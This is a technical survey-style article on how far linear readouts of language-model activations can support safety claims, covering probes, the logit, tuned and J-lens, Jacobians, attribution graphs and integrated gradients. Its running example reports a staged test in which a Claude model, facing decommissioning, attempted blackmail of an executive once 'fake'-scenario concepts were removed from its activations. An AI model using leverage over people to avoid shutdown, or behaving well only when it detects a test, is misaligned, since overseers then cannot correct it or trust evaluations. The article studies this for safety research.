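# When linear readouts of neural network activations can be trusted for safety claims

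## What a linear readout is and what it can be asked to show

A linear readout describes what a neural network holds partway through a computation. Researchers take a list of numbers from inside the network, multiply it by a fixed vector or matrix, and interpret the result, which may be a single score or a ranked list of words. They use readouts mostly on language models, the networks behind chatbots, which take a text and produce a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The method takes little computation and needs only access to the model's internals. Researchers also use it to support safety claims, such as that a model recognised a test or intended to deceive even though its output gave no sign of either. How far such a claim can be trusted depends on what the readout calculates and how much researchers infer from the result.

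### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, often thousands of numbers long, that every layer reads from and adds to. This running vector is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position, while the model processes a given input, is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out normalization:

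h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention step. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding W_U, to get one score per vocabulary token. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because layers add to the stream, a direction that carries some meaning at one layer can still carry it at later layers, so a single matrix multiplication has some chance of recovering that meaning.

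Everything that happens after layer ℓ is a function f, which takes the activation h and returns the final vector (with the rest of the context held fixed). This function is nonlinear, but calculus supplies a linear stand-in. For a single output score, the gradient is the vector of slopes: how fast the score changes as each number in h changes. For an output that is itself a vector, the full table of slopes is the Jacobian, J. Around a chosen activation h₀, the linearization point,

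f(h₀ + d) = f(h₀) + J d + remainder

and for a smooth function the remainder shrinks faster than d does. Take f(x) = x² at x = 1, where the slope is 2. For a step of 0.1 the linear formula gives 1.2 and the truth is 1.21. For a step of 3 it gives 7 and the truth is 16.

### The tools

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from an activation using a weight vector and an offset. Researchers fit both on activations whose labels are known, such as past or present tense, or true or false statements. In a simpler variant, they subtract one group's average activation from the other's and use the difference as the direction to measure along.

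The logit lens needs no fitting. It applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate activation, softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)), to produce a ranked list of tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) describes this as setting the contribution of every later layer to zero. The list is of little use on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT 125M, where Belrose et al. found that in more than half the layers the top token was often the input token.

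The tuned lens is meant to improve on the logit lens by adding a learned step. For each layer, training fits a matrix A and an offset b so that the logit lens applied to A h + b matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This requires only the model's own output, with no human labels. Because the lens is trained to predict the final answer, it may miss intermediate results the model computed to reach it.

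Gradient attribution estimates how much each part of an input or activation affects one output score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early example, applies it to image classifiers. It approximates the class score near a given image with a first-order expansion, then ranks the pixels by the size of the derivative. Applications to language models often multiply the gradient by the activation, or by the activation's difference from a reference value.

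Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens multiplies the activation by a Jacobian to the final layer, averaged over many contexts, and then applies the usual normalization and unembedding. Like the logit lens, it produces a ranked list of tokens.

### One word, four claims

In one of that paper's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed a scenario staged to test whether the model would attempt blackmail. In the scenario, an assistant with access to company email discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day. The researchers applied the J-lens to the prompt, before the model had produced any output, and found "fake" and "fictional" among the words it surfaced.

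Someone who sees "fake" on that list might conclude any of the following, in rising order of strength:

- The information is present. Something in the activation distinguishes staged scenarios from genuine ones.
- The model is disposed to say it. The activation makes the word "fake" more likely in the model's output, now or later, if the occasion arises.
- The model uses it in this computation. What the model goes on to do depends on that part of the activation.
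- Something is absent. On another transcript "fake" does not appear, and the observer concludes that the model took that scenario for real.

The last conclusion is the strongest because it covers every form in which the model could encode the information, including forms the readout cannot detect.

### Present, and ready to be said

One transcript cannot show even that the activations contain information about whether a scenario is staged, since a readout might also return "fake" for an email about a fake invoice. Showing this requires a set of staged and genuine scenarios, matched for subject and wording, and a readout that separates them on cases not used to build it.

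If the readout is a trained probe, it may also have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the classic check for this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, for parts of speech. They also built a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of 45 tags and keeps it wherever it occurs. Because the tags are arbitrary, the probe can do well only by memorizing which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

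A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorizing random tags. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was clearly more selective, so the first layer's lead may only mean that word identity is easier to read from it.

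*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted the need for controls but objected to this design, because it gives a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, one fixed tag. The best solution is then to memorize the tags, and the task hardly resembles language. Today's readouts also need other controls. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies directions obtained by subtracting averages, where the probe's capacity to memorize is no longer the main concern. It randomizes both the labels and the directions. A J-lens has no labels to shuffle, so the nearest equivalent control would be to check how often random directions or unrelated words score as high on the same text.

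Information can pass all of these checks and still not be reflected in the model's output. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested this with sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving, although Mary is the nearer noun. It compared the accuracy of the model's answer, the unembedding applied to intermediate layers (a logit lens without the normalization), and a linear probe on the same two-way choice. On questions about "promised"-type sentences, the small model Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered correctly 25% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The unembedding readout was right 67% of the time and the probe 90%. None of the seven models reversed this order when scores were averaged over the whole benchmark.

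Some of the gap comes from selection, since the probe and readout scores each come from their best layer, while the behaviour score involves no such choice. The benchmark also has only 48 items. But selection does not easily explain why a model picks the nearer noun three times out of four while a probe on its activations mostly recovers the right one.

The logit lens and the J-lens give better evidence than a probe for a claim about disposition because they end in the model's own unembedding. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical study of the J-lens, describes the lens's top tokens as what an activation disposes the model to say across contexts, which may differ from what it leads the model to say in any one context. Researchers could test such a claim directly by interrupting the model after the emails, asking what it thinks of them, and checking whether it calls them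 fake more often when the lens ranks "fake" highly.

### Present, but unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. They then trained a probe, a small nonlinear neural network, to tell past from present in other sentences. The probe was right 78 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was within two points of its accuracy on encoders trained with mixed tenses.

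Much of the information had come in with the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started from. When encoders started from random vectors instead, tense accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%. Control tasks do not catch this, because the probe detects information that is really in the activation, even though the training task did not need it. The "fake" reading could arise in the same way. Staged emails may differ in style from real ones, and the activation may encode that difference without it affecting what the model does next.

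Only an intervention can settle whether the model uses the information: the researcher changes that part of the activation and watches the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) does this in tiny transformers trained on nested brackets, where the correct mechanism is known exactly. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read nesting depth from the residual stream (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth), yet erasing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking one attention link, from a closing bracket back to its opener, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014.

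That result is not conclusive evidence against depth, because when the same researchers intervened inside the attention calculation, they found that the decoded directions do help to steer it. Barez and colleagues give a more general reason for caution, which is that a network may hold redundant copies of the same information, so that its behaviour survives the loss of one. So although a change in output after an intervention supports the claim that the network uses the information, the absence of a change doesn't rule it out.

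The probe's weights also cannot replace an experiment that intervenes on the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for true and false statements into features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe rarely flipped the model's behaviour. Selecting features by how active they were, as well as by alignment, flipped it nearly three times as often, in 17.6% of cases.

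In the blackmail scenario, evidence that the model uses the concept "fake" and related concepts has to come from removing them from its activations. When Anthropic researchers removed them, the model attempted blackmail in a small minority of runs, having never done so before.

### When the word does not appear

A linear readout's failure to recover information is weak evidence that the information is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the predicted count, but a linear probe recovered the count from them poorly. In the final layers, the probe recovered the count well, but activations at those positions no longer influenced the prediction.

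A claim that a concept is absent is stronger with a positive control, a case where the concept should be present and the same readout finds it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) includes one in its study of a model trained to accept whatever a special tag in the prompt states. It counts how often words related to falsity appear in the J-lens. When the original model met a false fact, these words appeared well above the baseline rate. In the trained model, they appeared about as often for a false fact inside the tag as for a true one. The lens and word list could therefore detect doubt, at least in the original model. But the researchers fitted the lens only on the original model, so if training had changed the direction that represents doubt, the lens might have missed it.

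"Fake" has the same problem, but worse. The basic J-lens has entries only for single tokens, so a concept like "an exercise that an evaluator wrote" has no entry of its own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also explicitly does not claim that all strategic or misaligned computation passes through the part of the activation that the lens describes. If "fake" is absent from a transcript, the model may be treating the scenario as real, or it may be representing the staging some other way.

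### A map for small changes

Researchers fit probes and the tuned lens on whole activations, and apply them to whole activations too. Gradients and Jacobians instead measure the effect of small changes to an activation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the J-lens as replacing the later layers with a first-order approximation, calculated from how a small perturbation of the activation shifts the final residual stream. The readout then multiplies the resulting Jacobian matrix by the entire activation h, even though the matrix was calculated from small perturbations.

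J applied to h points in the same direction as J applied to a thousandth of h, and the final normalization removes almost all of the difference in length, so both produce practically the same ranked list. Strictly, the list describes which words a slight push in the direction of h would favour, on average over the contexts used to compute J. A person who reads "fake" and draws a conclusion about safety wants to know what the whole activation does in one particular context. The two answers agree if the later layers behave almost linearly over the full length of h, but J alone is not enough to tell whether they do.

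## Measuring how far a local linear approximation holds

Calculus gives a formula for the error of a linear approximation. For a single output score f, a linearization point h₀ and a step d,

f(h₀ + d) = f(h₀) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient at h₀ and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The Hessian measures curvature, or how fast the slope itself changes. The equation is exact if H comes from the right point on the line between h₀ and h₀ + d. The last term is the remainder. If the curvature stays about the same along the way, doubling the step doubles the predicted change and quadruples the error.

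A bound on curvature gives a rough radius within which the linear approximation is usable. If the slope in the direction of the step is s and the curvature along the path never exceeds M, a step of length r has a predicted change of s·r and an error of at most ½Mr². The error is therefore at most 10% of the predicted change for steps up to 0.2s/M. This radius shrinks where curvature is large, as *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* points out, and also where the slope is small.

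The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At x = 0 its value is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25. For a step of 1 from there, the tangent line gives a change of 0.25 and the true change is 0.231, so the estimate is about 8% too high. For a step of 4, the tangent line gives a change of 1.0 and the true change is 0.482. That estimate would put the output at 1.5, above the sigmoid's upper limit of 1. Checking the curvature at the starting point would not have helped, because the sigmoid's second derivative is zero there and the error comes from curvature further along the step.

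### The step-size test

A useful value of M is hard to get for a whole language model, but researchers can measure the error directly:

1. Choose an activation h₀ and a direction that bears on the claim. For a claim about staged scenarios, this could be the difference between the activations for a staged scenario and a matched genuine one.
2. Compute the gradient or Jacobian at h₀. Use it to predict the change in output for a series of steps, from a tiny fraction of the distance between two real activations up to the full distance.
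3. For each step, put the altered activation back into the model at the same layer and position, run the remaining layers, and record the true change in the same output.
4. Plot the true change against the predicted one. The usable radius in that direction is the step at which the points leave the diagonal by more than a tolerance chosen beforehand.
5. Repeat for other inputs and directions.

The tiny steps also test the code. If the two numbers disagree there, the likely cause is a bug or rounding error.

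How long the steps need to be depends on the claim. A readout of a whole activation needs steps as long as the activation, but a claim about a single concept may need only steps as long as that concept's component of the activation, which can be much shorter.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran the third step of this test on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They altered the last token's activation at an early layer and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. They moved activations both in a straight line and by rotating them at constant length, which separates the effect of direction from that of length. Two real activations at that layer were typically about 50 units apart, so a step of that size is large but realistic.

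Rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a step of about two-thirds of the activation's length. When the rotation started from a random vector instead, the output began to change immediately.

### Flat regions and sharp boundaries

Random directions may have little to do with anything the model represents, so paths between real activations are more relevant to test. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 evenly spaced points on such paths. Each point was inserted at the last token after the first layer, and the study measured how far the final residual stream moved from its original value. If the later layers were linear along the path, a point 30% of the way across would produce 30% of the total movement.

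One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the final vector barely changed at first, then changed sharply, then barely changed again. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts sit in separate stable regions, while similar ones probably share a region.

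They then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts through models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was close to straight in untrained models and became sharper with training and model size. If the trend continues beyond 7 billion parameters, a linear approximation would do worst on the large models that safety claims are usually about. The effect may also vary by model family. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, although a later study with a different test found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B.

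These experiments recorded only the true change and did not compare it with a Jacobian's prediction. Still, no straight line can follow a curve that is flat, then steep, then flat. The straight curves are weaker evidence that a linear approximation holds, because they show only how far the final vector moved, and its direction could have changed along the way.

On a flat stretch, a Jacobian fails in the opposite way from the tangent at the centre of the sigmoid. It correctly gives almost no change for small steps, and then badly underestimates the change for any step that crosses the boundary. The sigmoid does the same from a different starting point. At x = −4 its slope is only 0.018, so for a step of 8 the tangent line gives a change of 0.14, while the true change is 0.96. (Attribution methods have a related problem with saturation, where the gradient is near zero although the input mattered.)

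In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the flat regions in GPT-2 Large. The regions were flatter and their boundaries sharper with more layers between the altered activation and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the effect, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The effect persisted in a version of the model without layer normalization. The size of the MLPs' Jacobians rose sharply at the boundaries.

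A Jacobian that spans many layers therefore probably has a smaller usable radius than one that spans a few. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* found a matching trend in Qwen3-8B, where the error left by the best single linear map fell as the starting layer moved closer to the final one.

Stable regions are also much larger than the regions in which a network is exactly linear. In a network built from ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it, the Jacobian stays constant until some unit crosses its threshold. Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between one prompt and another. They found hundreds or thousands, on paths that seemed to cross only one stable-region boundary. A few changed gates therefore don't show that an approximation has failed, so it has to be tested against the network's output.

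### The radius depends on direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far an activation has to rotate before the response in a late layer crosses a threshold. They first tried one threshold for every direction but abandoned it. With KL divergence as the measure, the most sensitive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least. A radius measured along random directions is therefore weak evidence of how far a linear approximation holds along the direction for "fake".

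Radii along two directions also don't fully determine the radius along a mixture of them. The study compared directions for single concepts, such as wealth and gender, with equal mixtures of two concepts. In six models, the activation had to move further along a mixture before the output changed than it would under a simple quadratic response. The effect is consistent but small. For wealth and gender, the fitted curve implies that the activation has to move about 6% further along an equal mixture, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. The researchers see this as evidence that models correct noise while preserving meaningful features, though they allow that a general robustness learned in training could also explain the flat regions.

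It is less clear whether the directions between real activations are especially sensitive. Heimersheim and Mendel at first found that they were. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then introduced a better random baseline, and Heimersheim noted in the earlier report that baseline effects might explain much of the difference. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) supports the original finding at the level of gradients. From GPT-2's third layer on, the loss was more sensitive along differences between real activations than along random directions, even those adjusted to match how activations vary. But a steep local slope doesn't show how far that slope continues, so this result can't replace the step-size test.

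The choice of starting point also matters. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied circular paths through pairs of activations in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models. They usually found a barrier between two real activations, which is a stretch where a small change in the input produces an unusually large change in the output. They generally found no barrier between two synthetic activations, even when these had the same average and covariance as real ones.

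Barrier height alone separated real pairs from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A step-size test on synthetic activations could therefore miss the boundaries that limit a linear readout. The researchers removed most of the context in some experiments to isolate the MLPs, so the barriers in a long conversation may differ.

### What normalization hides

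Even at the linearization point, the product of the Jacobian and the activation can leave out most of what the model computes because of normalization. Most current language models are "pre-norm", meaning they normalize the residual stream before each attention or MLP step and add the step's output to the unnormalized stream.

Consider a model with one such block left to run. Its output is

f(h) = h + g(n(h))

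where n is the normalization and g is everything the block computes from the normalized vector, with the other token positions held fixed. Normalization divides a vector by its own size, so n(2h) = n(h), and the same holds for any positive multiple of h. Moving h along its own direction therefore leaves n(h) unchanged, which means that the derivative of n in that direction is zero: J_n h = 0. By the chain rule,

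J_f h = h + J_g J_n h = h

The true output is h + g(n(h)). The ordinary Jacobian, applied to the activation at which it was computed, returns that activation and misses everything the block adds. Followed by the final normalization and unembedding, it would give exactly the same word list as the logit lens. (Real models add a tiny constant when they normalize, so the result is very slightly off.)

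The derivative is correct, because making h slightly longer makes the output longer by the same amount and leaves the block's contribution unchanged. The error is to treat J_f h as the part of the output that comes from h, when the block's whole contribution also comes from h.

With two blocks, the cancellation is only partial. If the first block adds u, the second block receives h + u. Changes along h + u don't affect the second normalization's output, but h + u generally points in a different direction from h. If K is the derivative of the second block's contribution with respect to its input, then K(h + u) = 0, and the full Jacobian applied to h gives h − Ku. The extra term, −Ku, is the second block's first-order response to shrinking u. Neither block's own contribution appears in the result.

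The J-lens avoids the exact cancellation because it averages Jacobians computed at many other activations, which point in other directions. Finlayson and colleagues ran into the same property of normalization when they first tried straight paths. Far from the origin, the layers did little more than add a constant vector to the activation, so the researchers switched to circular paths.

### Freezing the nonlinear parts

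One way to recover the missing contribution is to hold parts of the computation constant. Researchers run the model once on an input and record three kinds of numbers:

- attention patterns, the weights that set how much each position takes from every other position
- gates, the factors inside an MLP that let signals through or hold them back
- the sizes by which normalization divides.

They then compute the Jacobian as if these numbers were fixed, which reduces each operation to multiplication by a matrix. The model's output on that input stays the same, because the fixed numbers are the ones it computed there.

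Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied this to whole models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The result, which Golden called the detached Jacobian, has one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding (the vector the model starts with) by its matrix and adding the products reproduces the final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

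An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ at two lower levels of numerical precision. The error shrinks as precision increases, as it should if rounding is its only source. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output in the same comparison.

The matrices can be informative. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest directions in the detached Jacobian corresponded to words about bridges and the San Francisco area. But each input has its own matrices, and Golden writes that they become extremely different a short distance from that input.

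A single gate shows why an exact match says so little about nearby points. Many models use the Swish function, x·σ(x), in which the sigmoid acts as a gate on x. At x = 2 the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the gate gives the linear function 0.881x, which is exactly right at 2. Now move to 2.5:

| Method | Change in output from x = 2 to x = 2.5 |
|---|---|
| True function | 0.549 |
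| Ordinary tangent line | 0.545 |
| Frozen gate | 0.440 |

The frozen version misses a fifth of the change because it leaves out the change in the gate, which the ordinary slope includes. But multiplying that slope, 1.091, by x = 2 gives 2.182, well above the true output of 1.762. So the frozen version better accounts for the output at one point, though the tangent line better predicts the effect of a small change.

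For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly, whatever network produced y. The detached Jacobian is more meaningful than this matrix because it comes from the model's own weights, gates and attention patterns. But its reconstruction error at one input, however small, gives no information about how the model would behave on another.

Golden argues that nearby points matter less for language models, because real text supplies only a limited set of token embeddings. This is a fair defence when the aim is to describe how the model processed one prompt, but safety claims often go further. The claim that a model behaved well because it recognised a test is also a claim about what it would have done if it had not recognised the test. In that case the activation would be different, and the gates and attention patterns may be different too.

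### Attribution graphs

The same approach works with units that are easier to interpret than raw activations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to replace a model's MLPs. It rewrites their outputs as sums of features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. Only about a hundred features are active at a typical token. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model, the resulting model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

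To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a model that matches the original exactly on that prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators from the original run, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true MLP output. Apart from each feature's activation threshold, everything in the resulting model is linear, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. An attribution graph maps these contributions. They compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with the original function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

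The error terms show how much of the match comes from patching. They have no inputs in the graph, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an obfuscated request to write malware. The graph represented the obfuscated words almost entirely with error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

They also tested the graphs by removing features one at a time from the original model and checking whether downstream features changed as the graph implied. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. In another test, they perturbed the original model and its linearized copy in the same way. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

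The copy and the original model disagreed more in later layers, and the copy's errors were much greater in the size of the responses than in their direction. The researchers suspect normalization is the cause, because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the copy does not.

These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because the tests kept attention patterns fixed in the original model too, which excludes any error from attention that would have changed. When the important computation happens in attention, the graph can miss the explanation altogether. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B, 1945, when a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

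### Adding higher-order terms

The first-order approximation fails because it ignores curvature, so an obvious next step is to include it. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with jets, which are Taylor approximations that keep derivatives up to a chosen order. The logit lens is the order-zero case. The first-order version adds the derivative of the model's final step at the intermediate activation, multiplied by the difference between the final and intermediate activations.

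Averaged over 100 sentences, the output scores from these expansions had cosine similarities close to 1 with the scores of the original GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the first-order lens uses the model's true final activation to calculate the remaining distance, which builds in some of the agreement. Some of the expansions also combine several starting points, with weights that the researchers tuned to bring the result closer to the model's output. Cosine similarity also ignores errors in the overall size of the scores.

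Chen and colleagues present the expansions as a way to rewrite a computation so that people can interpret it, not to minimize error. They note that the remainder generally doesn't vanish as the order increases.

Adding higher-order terms can make an estimate worse. For the sigmoid at 0, the next nonzero term after the slope is −x³/48. At a step of 1, including this term improves the estimated change from 0.250 to 0.229, close to the true change of 0.231. At a step of 4, it moves the estimate from 1.0 to −0.333, which has the wrong sign, since the true change is 0.482. Adding more terms doesn't fix this, because the sigmoid's Taylor series at 0 converges only for steps shorter than π.

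## Choosing a baseline when the network is saturated

A correct gradient can attribute almost none of an output to the input that produced it. At x = 4, the sigmoid's value is 0.982 and its slope is 0.0177. Multiplying the slope by the distance to 0 gives an estimate that the output would fall by 0.0177 × 4 = 0.071 if x went back to 0. It would actually fall by 0.482, from 0.982 to 0.5. The estimate misses 85% of the fall because the sigmoid is saturated at x = 4, meaning its output has already levelled off.

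Saturation can hide the signals that safety claims depend on. If an activation carries a strong signal that a scenario is staged, a later unit may be so saturated that weakening the signal slightly doesn't change the unit's output. The signal's gradient-based score is then near zero, even if removing the signal entirely would change the model's behavior.

The usual remedy is to measure the effect against a baseline, a reference value that represents the absence of the signal. In the sigmoid example, the baseline was 0. Measuring against a baseline recovers the missing credit, but the result depends on the baseline as well as on the network.

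### Adding up slopes along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients. For an input x, a baseline x′ and an output score F, the attribution to feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the slope along that line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For the sigmoid, four steps are enough to see it work:

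1. Divide the path from 0 to 4 into four steps of length 1.
2. Take the slope in the middle of each step: 0.2350, 0.1491, 0.0701 and 0.0285.
3. Multiply each slope by the step length, which gives roughly the change in output over that step.
4. Add the changes. The total is 0.4827, and the true difference is 0.4820.

Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate outputs cancel and the sum equals σ(4) − σ(0). The flat stretch near 4 adds very little, but the sum also includes the steep stretch near 0, which the gradient at 4 does not capture.

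With a baseline of 2, where the sigmoid is already at 0.881, the attribution drops from 0.482 to 0.982 − 0.881 = 0.101. The function, input and method are unchanged. Both numbers are correct, because 0.482 is the effect of having 4 instead of 0 and 0.101 is the effect of having 4 instead of 2.

With several features, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which also provides a check on the arithmetic. If the four slopes come from the end of each step instead of the middle, the total is only 0.364, and the shortfall shows that the steps are too coarse. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

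### What the axioms settle

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which also uses a baseline but needs no path. DeepLIFT replaces each unit's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input between the baseline and the actual run. For the sigmoid, this ratio is 0.482/4 = 0.1205, and multiplying it by the input change of 4 gives the output change of 0.482 in one step.

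Sundararajan and colleagues judged attribution methods by two axioms. *Sensitivity* requires that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients fail this. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though the output differs from its value at a baseline of 0. DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity but not *implementation invariance*, which requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. DeepLIFT's attributions can depend on how a network arranges its calculation because its ratios, unlike gradients, generally don't obey the chain rule when functions have several inputs.

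This objection has less force when the goal is to describe one particular network. Two networks may compute identical outputs in different ways, and a researcher who studies internal activations wants to know how that particular network does it.

The axioms also don't determine which path to take from the baseline to the input. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, 1, and gives x₂ nothing. A method that switches features from baseline to input one at a time, and averages over both orders, gives each of them ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. Setting x₂ alone back to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so the zero from integrated gradients is easy to misread as meaning that x₂ has no effect.

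Sundararajan et al. (2017) argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric features alike. Others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave four new sets of axioms, and within a class of methods, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies each set. These results don't determine which baseline to use, because the axioms take the baseline as given.

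### Zero, blurred, random and averaged baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives a near-zero output and conveys a complete absence of signal. They suggest a black image for image models and setting every token's embedding to zero for text models, although no real text produces that input. They justify the text baseline on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

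With a fixed baseline, a feature gets zero attribution whenever it has the same value in the input and the baseline, because the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i. For example, if the baseline is black, the pixels of a black cat get zero attribution for the label "cat".

Every alternative has its own drawback. A blurred copy of the image barely differs from the original in smooth areas, so those areas get little credit. Random noise isn't tied to one colour, but the result changes with each draw. Averaging over many baselines, such as a sample of training images, makes the result more stable but still requires choosing the sample. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares baselines of these kinds, and later work cites it as evidence that the choice of baseline heavily influences the result.

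### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions of this kind can show how a model behaves near an input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Its theorem covers any method that is complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem therefore covers both integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages over combinations of features.

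The proof builds a model to order:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input, say an output that rises with feature j, and any number φ.
2. Let the model depend on feature j alone. By linearity, the attribution to j is then the attribution of a one-variable function.
3. By completeness, that attribution equals the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline (or its average, if there are several baselines).
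4. The chosen behaviour fixes the value at the input. Nothing has fixed the value at the baseline, so adjust it until the attribution equals φ.

Steps 1 to 4 also work for an output that falls with feature j. A model whose output rises with feature j can therefore have the same attribution as one whose output falls, and someone who sees only the attribution can't tell them apart. The theorem limits any rule that uses the attribution to choose between two hypotheses about local behaviour. The rule's lowest rate of correct answers among models where one hypothesis holds, plus its lowest rate among models where the other holds, can't exceed 1, which is the sum a coin flip achieves.

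The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the input and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that combine the chosen local behaviour with simple piecewise linear continuations elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption.

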